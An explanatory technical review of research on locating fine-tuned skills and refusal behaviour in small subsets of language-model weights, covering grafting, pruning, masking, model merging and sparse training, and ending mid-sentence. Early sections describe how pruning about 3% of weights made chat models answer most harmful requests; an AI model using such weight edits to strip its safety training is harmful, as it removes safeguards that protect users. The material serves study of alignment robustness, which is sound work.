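# Locating fine-tuned skills and safety behaviour in small subsets of a model's weights

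## What it means to locate a skill or a refusal in a model's weights

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given the preceding text. The result depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set in stages. Pretraining on a very large amount of text gives the model its general command of language. Fine-tuning, a much shorter round of further training, then adds specific skills, such as sorting film reviews into good and bad, or behaviours, such as refusing to help with fraud. To locate a skill or a refusal in the weights means to find out which of them are responsible for it.

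A very small share of a model's weights sometimes seems to carry a fine-tuned skill or the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, recovered more than 95% of a fine-tuned model's performance by copying about 0.01% of its weights into the original model. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, made chat models answer over 90% of harmful requests, up from none, by removing about 3% of their weights. How much these results mean depends on what counts as a small change, and on what it means for some weights to "carry" a skill that the network may also hold elsewhere.

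### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Each token is represented by an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At each token position, the embedding is the starting value of a running total to which every later part of the network adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream.

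The parts come in layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, and each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions: each of its "heads" takes something from the residual stream of earlier tokens and adds it to the stream of the current one. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron; some papers say feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream x by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function g, and multiplies by a second matrix:

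MLP(x) = g(x W_in) W_out

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the running total into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard layout, in which each layer has four square attention matrices and two MLP matrices. Each MLP matrix is four times as large as an attention matrix, so the MLP holds two thirds of the layer's weights.

The entries of these matrices are weights, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes an input. Panigrahi and colleagues prefer to locate a skill in the weights, because each activation depends on the input and on many weights at once. Knowing that a unit responds strongly to film reviews does not show which weights the fine-tuned skill depends on.

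A normalising step called LayerNorm comes before each block. It recentres the stream, rescales it to a standard size, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note that these few scales can be folded into the matrix that follows without altering what the model computes. Changing one scale therefore has the same effect as rescaling a whole row of thousands of weights in that matrix, so the number of weights counted as changed depends partly on how the network is written down.

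The word "neuron" is also ambiguous. Ferrando and colleagues use it for one hidden unit of an MLP block, which is one of the numbers that come out of g, while Wei and colleagues use it for a single entry of a weight matrix. In a plain MLP block with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, each hidden unit has 4,096 incoming weights and 4,096 outgoing weights, so anyone who takes Wei and colleagues' "safety-critical neurons" for hidden units will overestimate the number of weights involved by a factor of thousands.

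### How fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, uses example answers. For a prompt x and a target answer y, training adjusts the weights to lower the loss

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, earlier tokens of y)

which is small when the model gives each token of the target a high probability. To teach refusal, developers mix in harmful prompts whose target answer is a refusal. They do not need many. According to work that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites, a share of about 5% refusal examples often suffices for safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. In the version of the loss in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), harmful prompts get a weighting α and ordinary prompts 1 − α, and a larger α buys safety at some risk to ordinary performance.

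Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method, learns from these pairs without a separate model to score answers, as *RISA* (2026) explains. In safety training, the better answer is a refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes trying refusals written by people, then settling on refusals that the developers' own model produced when a system prompt led it to decline.

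In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers, a rule or a second model gives each one a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded answers more likely, so no target answer is needed. Developers often run SFT first and RL afterwards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes this sequence at OpenAI, where earlier models learned to either comply or refuse. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so that a partial but harmless answer can score well. Wei and colleagues studied Llama 2 chat models, which refuse outright, but a model with the newer training may not have a single refusal behaviour to locate.

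None of these objectives specifies where in the network the change should go. Ordinary fine-tuning computes how a small change to each weight would affect the loss or the reward, then adjusts all the weights. Panigrahi and colleagues thought it natural to expect that a new skill would end up spread across the model.

### The weight difference and the mask

Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, position by position, and the result is the weight difference, or, in the vocabulary of *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), the task vector. Adding all of it back to the original model gives the fine-tuned model. A mask picks out a part of it. The mask is a list as long as the list of weights, with a one for every weight in the chosen subset and a zero for every other. Grafting multiplies the weight difference by the mask, entry by entry, and adds what survives to the original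 weights:

grafted = original + mask × (fine-tuned − original)

Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's four weights from (0.50, −0.20, 0.10, 0.80) to (0.52, −0.90, 0.10, 0.75). The difference is (0.02, −0.70, 0, −0.05). The mask (0, 1, 0, 0) grafts only the second fine-tuned weight onto the original model, which gives (0.50, −0.90, 0.10, 0.80).

Pruning also needs a mask, but it sets the chosen weights of the fine-tuned model to zero. With the same mask, the result is (0.52, 0, 0.10, 0.75). The second weight was −0.20 before fine-tuning, so setting it to zero does not restore the original model. Pruning is therefore not the reverse of grafting, because it can remove what the model learned in pretraining as well as what fine-tuning added.

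### Three senses of a small change

When a paper reports that a small change to a model was enough, it may mean that few weights changed, that the change had low rank, or that training had few numbers to adjust. A single weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, or 16.8 million in total, can show how these claims differ.

Changing one weight alters one entry. A change of this sort, confined to a small share of the weights, is sparse.

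A rank-one change to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix is defined by a column of 4,096 numbers and a row of 4,096 numbers. The change at each position is the product of the matching column and row entries. This takes only 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% of the size of the matrix, but can alter all 16.8 million entries. The change is small in the sense that, for any input vector, it only adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the output. Hu and colleagues built their widely used training method, LoRA, on sums of a few such products. They froze the original matrix, trained only the columns and rows, and found that a rank of one or two can be enough in GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288.

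Sparse changes can have high rank. Changing only the diagonal entries of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, and all of them, alters just one weight in 4,096. But the change has the full rank of 4,096, so it can't be described with a few directions.

Another measure of size is the number of values that training can choose. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought a Qwen2.5 model with about 7.6 billion weights to 91% on a set of mathematical word problems by training 13 numbers with RL. Their method takes the main directions of each existing weight matrix, mixes them through fixed random matrices, and uses the trained numbers to set how much of each mixture to add. Many matrices share the same trained numbers. The 13 numbers fill only 26 bytes, but they change matrices across the whole network, so the result does not show that the skill sits in 13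 places.

| Change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Numbers to choose | Entries it can alter | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every diagonal entry | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Rank-one product | 8,192 | 16.8 million | 1 |
| 13 numbers acting through fixed matrices | 13 | 16.8 million | low, fixed by the design |

### Sufficient, necessary and redundant

A subset of weights is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it alone produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour. These are different properties, as a very small invented network shows.

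Suppose a network's input is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Hidden unit A multiplies the input by weight a, and hidden unit B multiplies it by weight b. The network refuses whenever A and B add up to at least 1. Before fine-tuning, both weights are 0, so the network never refuses. Fine-tuning sets both to 1.

If we graft a alone into the original model, a harmful request gives A = 1 and B = 0. The sum reaches the threshold of 1, so the network refuses. This makes a sufficient for refusal, and by the same reasoning so is b. If we instead set a to 0 in the fine-tuned model, unit B still supplies 1 and the network still refuses, so a is not necessary, and neither is b. The refusal disappears only when both are removed. If the threshold were 2, each weight would be necessary but not sufficient on its own.

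With this kind of redundancy, one team could report that the refusal is in a and another that it is in b, and both would be right even though their subsets share no weights. A third team that removed one weight at a time would find neither.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the same argument about activations, where researchers have found redundancy in real models. When an attention head that matters for a task is removed, "backup" heads may take over part of its work. In one study the paper cites, the rest of the network made up for about 70% of the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that any backup switches on in response to the removal. In the four models they studied judging whether statements are true, one or two MLP neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect, and many later units were already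 counteracting those neurons in the intact model. Weakening the main neurons shrinks this opposition in proportion, which looks like a repair. On either account, a removal test can understate how much the removed part contributed.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) tested weights for both sufficiency and necessity. In a billion-parameter model, it found a subset of 0.17% of the non-embedding weights that, with the others set to zero, closely reproduced the crude predictions one can make from the current token alone. Removing that subset ruined the model's text, while removing a random subset of the same size and layout had almost no effect. This control is important because it shows that the damage came from removing those particular weights. The subset was sufficient for crude predictions but necessary for fluent ones, so the two tests measured different behaviours. Sufficiency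 also depends on the rest of the network. Chang and Bergen's subset worked with the other weights at zero, whereas a graft can draw on everything the pretrained model already does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a sensible standard for strong evidence, which includes restoring the behaviour, destroying it, and getting the same effect on examples not used in the search.

### Measuring safety and utility

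Experiments usually measure refusal by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Wei and colleagues gave their models 100 harmful instructions, both under normal use and under two kinds of deliberate attack, and counted an attack as successful when the reply lacked typical refusal phrases. This rule is easy to apply but crude, because it also counts gibberish, refusals in unexpected words, and harmless partial answers of the kind that OpenAI now rewards.

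The second measure, utility, is performance on ordinary, harmless tasks, and it catches some of these errors. Wei and colleagues averaged accuracy over six standard tests of reading, common sense and school science. If attack success rises and utility stays about the same, the chosen weights had more to do with refusing than with general ability, but if utility also drops sharply, the experimenters may have broken the model. Refusal and general ability are hard to separate completely, because a model has to understand a request for steps to commit fraud before declining it, and some weights presumably serve both purposes. The six tests also have fixed answer options, so a model could pass them while writing noticeably worse prose.

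### Few weights, many activations

Even if a handful of weights carries a skill, measurements of activations suggest that the fine-tuned model differs internally from the original when the skill is not in use. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites the observation that fine-tuning on a narrow task shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that the shift reveals what the fine-tuning was about. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies this idea by translating the activation differences into the vocabulary tokens they favour.

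The effects of a small weight change spread partly because of the architecture. Changing one entry of an MLP block's output matrix changes one coordinate of the residual stream at every position where the matching hidden unit is active. The next LayerNorm rescales the whole stream by an amount that depends on all its coordinates, and the next matrices multiply the altered coordinate into thousands of outputs. A few layers later, almost every activation is at least slightly different.

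Fine-tuning shifts activations throughout the network, even when a few weights suffice for the skill. These shifts could come from those few weights, or from the many small adjustments that fine-tuning made everywhere else, which a graft leaves out. It is unclear whether the skill depends on the shifts.

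## Transplanting a few fine-tuned weights into the original model

A graft tests whether a subset of the fine-tuned weights is sufficient for a skill. Panigrahi and colleagues ran this test in 2023 on RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model that fills in missing words. It is tiny by current standards, with about 85 million weights in its transformer layers.

They fine-tuned it separately on 13 tasks. In seven, the model classifies a single piece of text, for instance by labelling a film review positive or negative. In the other six, it compares two texts, for instance to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). The training sets had either 64 or 4,096 examples per class.

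### Searching for the mask

The grafted model has weights θ_pre + γ × (θ_ft − θ_pre), where θ_pre are the original weights, θ_ft are the fine-tuned weights and γ is the mask. The aim is to find the mask with at most s ones that gives the grafted model the lowest loss on the task.

Nobody can try every mask. The number of ways to choose 8,500 weights out of 85 million has more than 37,000 digits. Gradient descent can't search the masks directly either, because a mask entry jumps from 0 to 1 with nothing in between. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore let the entries take intermediate values, using the sigmoid function σ(S) = 1/(1 + e^(−S)), which turns any number S into one between 0 and 1. They started from a base mask of the weights that had moved most during fine-tuning, and gave every weight its own S:

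γ = γ_base × (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ_base) × σ(S)

A mask entry keeps its value from the base mask when σ(S) is near 0 and flips when σ(S) is near 1. All the σ(S) start near 0, and a short run of gradient steps then flips the entries that help most. For the main results, the base mask held the 0.001% of weights that moved most during fine-tuning (about 850), and the final mask held at most 0.01% (just under 8,500).

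Why not simply take the weights that moved most? The chain rule gives a reason. If we raise one mask entry slightly, the loss changes at the rate

∂L/∂γ_i = (∂L/∂θ_i) × (θ_ft,i − θ_pre,i)

which is the slope of the loss at that weight times the distance the weight moved. Suppose one weight moved by 0.5 where the slope is −0.01, and another moved by 0.05 where the slope is −1. Grafting the first lowers the loss by about 0.005 and grafting the second lowers it by about 0.05, yet a ranking by movement puts the first one well ahead. In the experiments, masks based on movement alone did much worse than learned masks when the number of weights was small.

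Sensitivity alone is also a poor guide to which weights to transplant. Panigrahi and colleagues grafted the weights to which the original model's predictions were most sensitive, as measured by Fisher information. Grafting 0.01% of weights this way gave 65.1% accuracy on QNLI, compared with 84.7% for the learned mask and 50.7% for a random one. The sensitive weights and the learned mask overlapped by only about 8%.

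### Accuracy, and agreement with the fine-tuned model

With 4,096 examples per class, average accuracy on the single-sentence tasks was 92.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 91.3% with the grafts. On the two-sentence tasks, it was 84.3% after fine-tuning and 80.9% with the grafts. These are strong results given that each graft transplants one weight in ten thousand and involves no retraining afterward.

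The grafted model does not fully reproduce the fine-tuned model's answers, however. The two agreed on about 95% of single-sentence test examples and 89% of two-sentence ones. On QNLI, they disagreed on 11.1% of examples, although the grafted model's accuracy was only 3.3 points lower. QNLI has two possible answers, so exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. The fine-tuned model was therefore the correct one on about 7.2% of all examples, and the grafted model on about 3.9%.

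The main claim is that the grafts recover over 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. This figure is the graft's accuracy divided by the fine-tuned model's accuracy, so it includes what the model could already do before fine-tuning. On QNLI, 84.7 divided by 88.0 is 96%. But QNLI has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50. Measured from that baseline, fine-tuning added 38.0 points and the graft recovered 34.7 of them, or 91%.

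The random grafts give a measured baseline, so there is no need to assume 50. Copying 8,500 random fine-tuned weights into the original model should leave it almost unchanged.

| Task (4,096 examples per class) | Fine-tuned | Graft | Random graft | Share of score | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 92.3 | 92.4 | 77.8 | 100% | 101% |
| AG News, news topics | 92.7 | 91.1 | 65.8 | 98% | 94% |
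| QNLI, question and answer | 88.0 | 84.7 | 50.7 | 96% | 91% |
| QQP, duplicate questions (F1 score) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 51.6 | 96% | 88% |

The original model could already sort most film reviews correctly, so fine-tuning had less to add, and a small graft recovered all of the gain. On the harder tasks, grafting did not recover around a tenth of the gain. Other work commonly measures the share of the gain recovered. For example, *Beyond Learning* (2026), which moves modules between language models, scores a transplant by how much of the gap between the two models it closes. Panigrahi and colleagues used such a measure in their experiments with several tasks, but not for their headline result.

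With 4,096 examples per class, the 95% figure holds for every task, though only barely for some. With 64 examples per class, three tasks fall short: question classification (TREC) at 93%, paraphrase detection (MRPC) at 93% and one of the inference tasks (SNLI) at 94%.

Panigrahi and colleagues repeated the experiment on the small version of GPT-2, which generates text from left to right as current chat models do. It needed larger grafts of up to 42,500 weights (0.05%). With 4,096 examples, three of the six two-sentence tasks again came out slightly under 95%. With 64 examples, GPT-2 barely learned most of the two-sentence tasks, so those grafts had little to recover.

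On QNLI, enlarging the graft from 0.01% of the weights to 1% raised accuracy from 84.7% to 86.5%, still 1.5 points below the fully fine-tuned model's 88.0%. Using a hundred times as many weights recovered only about half of the missing accuracy. Most of the skill seems to fit into a few thousand weights, with the small remainder spread over a great many others.

The skill stayed nearly as compact with more training data. With up to 50,000 examples per class, about twelve times as many as before, grafting 0.03% of the weights kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's score on all four datasets tested.

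### Why the grafts are better calibrated

The grafts had one clear advantage over the models they came from. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the answers into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |confidence_m − accuracy_m|

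where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. On QNLI this error fell from 10.2 points in the fine-tuned model to 1.0 in the graft. On average it fell from 7.5 to 2.5 on single-sentence tasks and from 13.2 to 3.6 on two-sentence tasks.

The fine-tuned models had learned their training examples perfectly, and on new examples they were confident even when wrong. A graft of a few thousand weights can't fit thousands of examples that closely, and its accuracy on training and test data differed by only about one percentage point. This suggests that a sparse graft leaves out some of the detail the fine-tuned model memorised.

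The grafts also did better than the fine-tuned models on unfamiliar text. A model fine-tuned on QNLI scored 62.1% on the inference task SNLI, while its sparse graft scored 80.1%. When the new texts resembled the training texts, grafting gave little or no benefit.

At least part of the graft's benefit probably comes from staying close to the original model, which weakens Panigrahi and colleagues' suggestion that the graft isolates the "core" of the skill. They also tried a cruder method, averaging the original and fine-tuned weights across the whole network without locating the skill. In one transfer between inference tasks, averaging reached 79.6% on the new task, against 80.0% for the graft, although it lost more accuracy on the task the model was trained for. In another transfer, averaging did better than the graft.

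They also offer a theoretical guarantee. Suppose we retrain only s chosen weights on n examples, and each weight can take q values. If N is the number of different masks the search might return, then with probability 1 − δ the part of the excess test error due to limited data is at most

2 √((s log q + log N + log(1/δ)) / n)

The bound shrinks with fewer weights, which fits the small gap between training and test accuracy. But with the actual 5,000 weights and 8,192 examples, the bound guarantees nothing, because it comes to about 1.3 even if each weight has only two possible values, and the loss in the theorem never exceeds 1. The measured one-point gap is much better evidence of generalization. Panigrahi and colleagues also remark that masks from different training samples of one task overlap heavily, but they give no figure.

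### Dependence on the optimiser

All the results so far come from models fine-tuned with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss. Developers of large language models more often use AdamW or a similar optimizer. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned with AdamW on SST-2 and QNLI, they found no sparse graft that performed well.

A likely explanation is that AdamW divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight with consistently small gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. This spreads the training change over many more weights. The fine-tuned model may be just as accurate, but a few thousand of its weights no longer make up most of the useful change.

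Panigrahi and colleagues could bring the sparse grafts back by adding a penalty to the fine-tuning loss, proportional to the total distance that all the weights move:

loss + λ Σ |θ_i − θ_pre,i|

Each unit of movement now adds the same penalty, so training tends to leave a weight unchanged if moving it would hardly help with the task. Whether a skill is confined to few weights therefore depends partly on how the developers trained the model. A sparse graft found in a model trained with SGD is weak evidence about a chat model trained with AdamW.

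### Biases, lottery tickets and retraining

BitFit fine-tunes only the biases, the constant offsets added after matrix multiplications. They make up about 0.1% of the weights, and training them alone gave 87.8% on QNLI, nearly as good as training all the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning does not put the skill in the biases, however. When Panigrahi and colleagues grafted only the biases from an ordinary fine-tuned model, the skill did not transfer. BitFit shows that training can put a skill in the biases when no other weights can change, but this is little evidence of where the skill goes when all of them can.

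The learned masks pass both tests. Copying the fine-tuned values into the masked positions gave 84.7% on QNLI. Training only those positions, starting from the original model, gave 87.4% and kept most of the improvement in calibration. But the retrained version did much worse on unfamiliar text, scoring 66.4% on SNLI against 80.1% for the version with copied values. So the values that full fine-tuning gave these weights matter, as well as their positions.

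Grafting also differs from the better-known search for "lottery tickets". The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network when retrained with the other weights set to zero. A graft keeps the other weights at their pretrained values and needs no retraining. When Panigrahi and colleagues zeroed the other weights without retraining, they recovered none of the skill, even when they kept 90% of the fine-tuned weights. The few thousand weights in a sparse graft redirect abilities that the rest of the network learned in pretraining, and can't classify anything by themselves.

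### Several tasks in one model

Panigrahi and colleagues also tested whether different skills use different weights. They fine-tuned one RoBERTa model on eight datasets at once, then learned a separate mask for each dataset, this time starting from an empty base mask. The masks overlapped very little, though those for related tasks, such as two kinds of review, overlapped somewhat more than those for unrelated tasks.

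Grafting one task's weights improved performance on that task and closely related ones, but did little for the others. The benefit sometimes went only one way. The weights for MRPC, the task of judging whether two news sentences mean the same thing, also helped with identifying duplicate questions, but the weights for duplicate questions did not help with MRPC. Combining the masks of several tasks kept about 70% of the accuracy gain on those tasks, or about 80% after ten further gradient steps on the combined mask. These figures are shares of the gain, so they are not comparable with the 95% from the single-task experiments.

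Some of this separation may come from the search. When Panigrahi and colleagues started every task's search from the same set of weights, those that had changed most during fine-tuning, the masks overlapped more. Redundancy in the network could also lead the searches to different weights.

When trained with AdamW, the multi-task model had sparse grafts without a movement penalty, while the single-task models needed one. Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that learning many tasks together pushes the model to keep those tasks separate. If so, chat models, which learn many tasks at once, might be easier to graft from than the single-task AdamW result suggests.

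Training each task in a separate set of weights can also protect old skills. Training one model on QNLI, then news topics, then film reviews cut its QNLI accuracy from 88.0% to 67.5%. When each new task could change only weights outside the earlier tasks' masks, QNLI accuracy was still 86.5%. But someone must specify the task so that the system can load the right set of weights.

### Localize-and-Stitch

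He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, used grafts to merge several fine-tuned models into one. Averaging all the weights tends to fail because the changes for one task interfere with those for another. Transplanting only a small region from each model should reduce this interference.

They simplified the search. With τ for the weight difference, it minimises

L(θ_pre + σ(S) × τ) + λ Σ σ(S)

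and then rounds each σ(S) to 0 or 1. The first term rewards good performance on the task and the second charges a price λ for each weight in the mask. The flipping formula disappears, and the price controls the size of the mask, where Panigrahi and colleagues had relied on stopping early.

Transplanting 1% of the weights, a hundred times as many as in the earlier grafts, gave an average of 80.4% on twelve of the same RoBERTa tasks, which is 99% of the fine-tuned score of 81.1%. An image model also kept 99% of its fine-tuned score across eight tasks. When He and colleagues ran the older search for comparison, it did nearly as well on the text tasks, at 80.1%, and somewhat worse on images, at 87.1% against 89.5%. For text, then, the new objective is tidier but hardly more accurate.

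The third model, GPT2-XL, has about 1.5 billion weights and generates text. Its graft kept 95% of the fine-tuned model's average score over three benchmarks, but this is less impressive than it looks. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the fine-tuned model scored 27.3% and the graft 26.4%, or 97% as much. Guessing gives 25%, however, so the fine-tuned model was only 2.3 points above chance, and the graft kept 1.4 of those points. MMLU therefore gives little evidence about where the skill is located, because the fine-tuned model hardly has it.

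He and colleagues used the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either, to measure how much the masks of different tasks overlap. Most pairs scored below 5%. Two random masks that each cover 1% of the weights would score about 0.5%, so a score below 5% can still be several times higher than chance. The four tasks about positive and negative opinions had overlaps above 10%, and they changed the shared weights in almost the same direction.

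Merging all twelve RoBERTa models this way gave an average of 75.9%, compared with 56.3% for plain averaging and 81.1% for the twelve separate models. Smaller regions seem to reduce interference. When no data were available for the search, He and colleagues took the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning, but they needed 5% to 10% of all weights instead of 1%.

He and colleagues also report that the masks concentrate in the LayerNorm weights, the learned scales and offsets of the normalising steps. This must mean that the search picks a much larger share of the LayerNorm weights than of the big matrices, since LayerNorm can supply at most about 4% of the mask. RoBERTa-base has fewer than 40,000 LayerNorm weights in its layers, while a 1% mask holds around 850,000 weights. He and colleagues suggest that the LayerNorm weights adjust the model to text unlike its pretraining data. These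 weights were also prominent in the 2023 grafts, along with the attention matrices that produce the "values" passed between positions and the first matrix of each MLP block. One LayerNorm scale acts like a whole row of ordinary weights, so counting weights understates how much of the computation such a mask can change.

### Grafting in recent generative models

RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 are old models now, and picking a label is a much simpler skill than writing a program or declining a dangerous request. Few researchers have tried grafting on modern generative models, and nobody seems to have directly repeated the 2023 experiment by moving a few thousand individual weights into a recent chat model. The closest tests move far more weights or measure something else. The term "grafting" is also used more loosely now. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses it for training an update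 on a base model and adding the whole update to the instruction-tuned version, which doesn't identify the weights responsible for a skill.

*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested Localize-and-Stitch and seven other merging methods on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion weights. The skills included mathematics, coding and safety, with safety measured largely by how often the model refused harmful requests. Localize-and-Stitch was consistently among the best methods. Merging retained over 90% of the specialists' scores on the larger pretrained models, and the best methods retained about 80% on the smaller ones. This is encouraging for the idea that a limited part of the weight difference is enough for a useful model. But the scores are for five skills merged together, so a loss could come from a poor mask or from interference between skills. The percentages are also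 again shares of the total score.

Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, worked with specialised versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each weight the score

½ × H_ii × (θ_ft,i − θ_pre,i)²

where H_ii is the curvature of the loss at that weight, estimated from statistics that Adam collects during training anyway. Like the earlier search, this combines how far a weight moved with how much the loss depends on it. Weights with low scores go back to their original values.

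The masks that Mahdavinia and colleagues display keep 40% of the changes, which is 4,000 times the share in the RoBERTa grafts. The goal was a good merged model, so a smaller share might also work. Unlike the grafts, the masks concentrate in the token embeddings and in the early attention matrices that determine which positions each token attends to. So far there is no sign that fine-tuned skills go to a standard place in a transformer.

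In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) studied at which words a model uses its fine-tuned weights to recall newly learned facts. They taught Llama 3, Gemma, Pythia and GPT2-XL invented facts about which actors appeared together in films, then switched between the original and fine-tuned weights while the model read a sentence. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last word before the answer almost restored the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere except those two places restored almost none of it.

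This design tests necessity more cleanly than pruning, because it resets the excluded parts to their original values instead of zero. It also revealed redundancy. In some models and sentences, either place alone was enough, because the model could attach the fact to the actor's name early or retrieve it at the end. In Gemma and Llama, this late retrieval depended mostly on the MLP blocks of the later layers and on the matrices that write the attention output to the residual stream. But Nief and colleagues swapped whole matrices, so their result locates a fact in a stage of the computation and can't show whether a few individual weights would be enough.

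The largest recent transplants involve reasoning. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied blocks of neighbouring layers, 15% to 35% of the network, from reasoning-trained models into instruction-tuned models of the same design. They did this for six sets of Ministral, Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They chose layers where reasoning training had changed how the layer's activations relate to those in the other layers.

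Grafts in the chosen layers raised accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, though accuracy fell in two models on one set. Grafts of the same width in other layers lowered average accuracy, so mixing two models at random is unlikely to explain the modest gains. Models with grafts in the chosen layers also still solved 92% of the problems they could solve before grafting, compared with 82% for grafts elsewhere.

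Lee and colleagues also found that the size of the change in a layer's weights did not predict how useful the layer was. Across twelve comparisons, the median correlation between the size of the change and their activation-based measure was −0.014. Grafts placed where the weights had changed most did worse on every model and every problem set. The size of the change is therefore a poor guide for choosing whole layers in current models, as it was for choosing single weights in RoBERTa.

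## Training only a few numbers, chosen at random or by design

A learned mask can pick out a few thousand fine-tuned weights that are enough for a task. This would be stronger evidence about where the skill is if most other small subsets didn't work. But a model can often learn a task when only a small subset of its weights is trained, even if that subset was chosen without looking at the task.

### Intrinsic dimension

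The idea goes back to *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018), which proposed training a network in a random subspace. Training adjusts a short list of d numbers, z, and a fixed random matrix P spreads them over all D weights:

θ = θ_0 + P z

If a model has three weights and training adjusts only two numbers, the weights can move only on a randomly tilted plane through their starting point. The intrinsic dimension is the fewest trained numbers with which training still finds a good solution. It was 10 for the paper's toy problem.

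*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied this to pretrained language models. To reach 90% of the score of full fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large needed only 207 trained numbers for paraphrase detection (MRPC) and 774 for duplicate questions, while the smaller RoBERTa-base needed 896 for each. Larger models generally needed fewer, and the number fell steadily as pretraining went on.

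The threshold is generous because it is a share of the score, not of the gain over guessing. In Aghajanyan and colleagues' example, full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy. If the task had two equally common answers, about three quarters of the gain over guessing would be enough to meet the threshold.

A random projection changes every weight slightly. If the projection matrix P contains only zeros and ones, arranged so that each trained number changes a single weight, the method becomes sparse training.

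### Training a random subset of the weights

In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) used a sparse random mask to choose which weights to fine-tune from their pretrained values, and froze the rest. They tested three sizes of OPT, a family of text generators, training on 1,000 examples from each of eleven language tasks. The masks selected weights only from the query and value matrices of the attention blocks, which help determine which tokens the model draws on at each position and what information it takes from them.

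In the 13-billion-weight model, training 0.1% of the weights gave the same average score as training all of them. Training 0.001% cost only 0.7 points more. In the smallest model the same cut cost 5 points, and Xu and Zhang conclude that larger models tolerate sparser masks. But 0.001% is about 130,000 weights in the largest model and only 1,250 in the smallest. When the number of trained weights is about the same, the difference between the models nearly vanishes:

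| Model | Share trained | Weights trained | Average score | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.1% | about 125,000 | 62.06 | 62.36 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.01% | about 130,000 | 70.34 | 70.16 |
| OPT-13B | 0.001% | about 130,000 | 75.15 | 75.82 |

So a larger model may simply have more weights to spare at any given percentage.

The averages somewhat overstate how well the method works. On one of the eleven tasks, a test of what a pronoun refers to, most methods scored close to 63.5% at every model size, which suggests that the models had learned little beyond giving the more common answer. The training sets were also very small, and a random subset that is big enough for a small dataset can be too small for a large one. Training 0.01% of the middle-sized model matched full fine-tuning with 1,000 examples of a reading task called MultiRC, but with all 27,300 examples it scored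 74.5%, compared with 81.2% for full fine-tuning.

The arrangement of the trained weights also affects performance. When Xu and Zhang trained 0.001% of the largest model's weights, its average score was 75.2 with the trained weights scattered across the matrices and 71.5 with them grouped in whole columns.

### Why smaller subsets must move further

Random masks had a poor reputation in earlier work, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, seems to be the reason. A simplified calculation shows why it has to rise. Suppose the output must change by 1 to solve the task, and moving any weight by a small amount ε changes the output by gε. If all D weights move equally, each must move 1/(gD). If only a share p of them can move, each must move 1/(gpD), which is 1/p times as far. The total distance, measured as the square root of the summed squares, is

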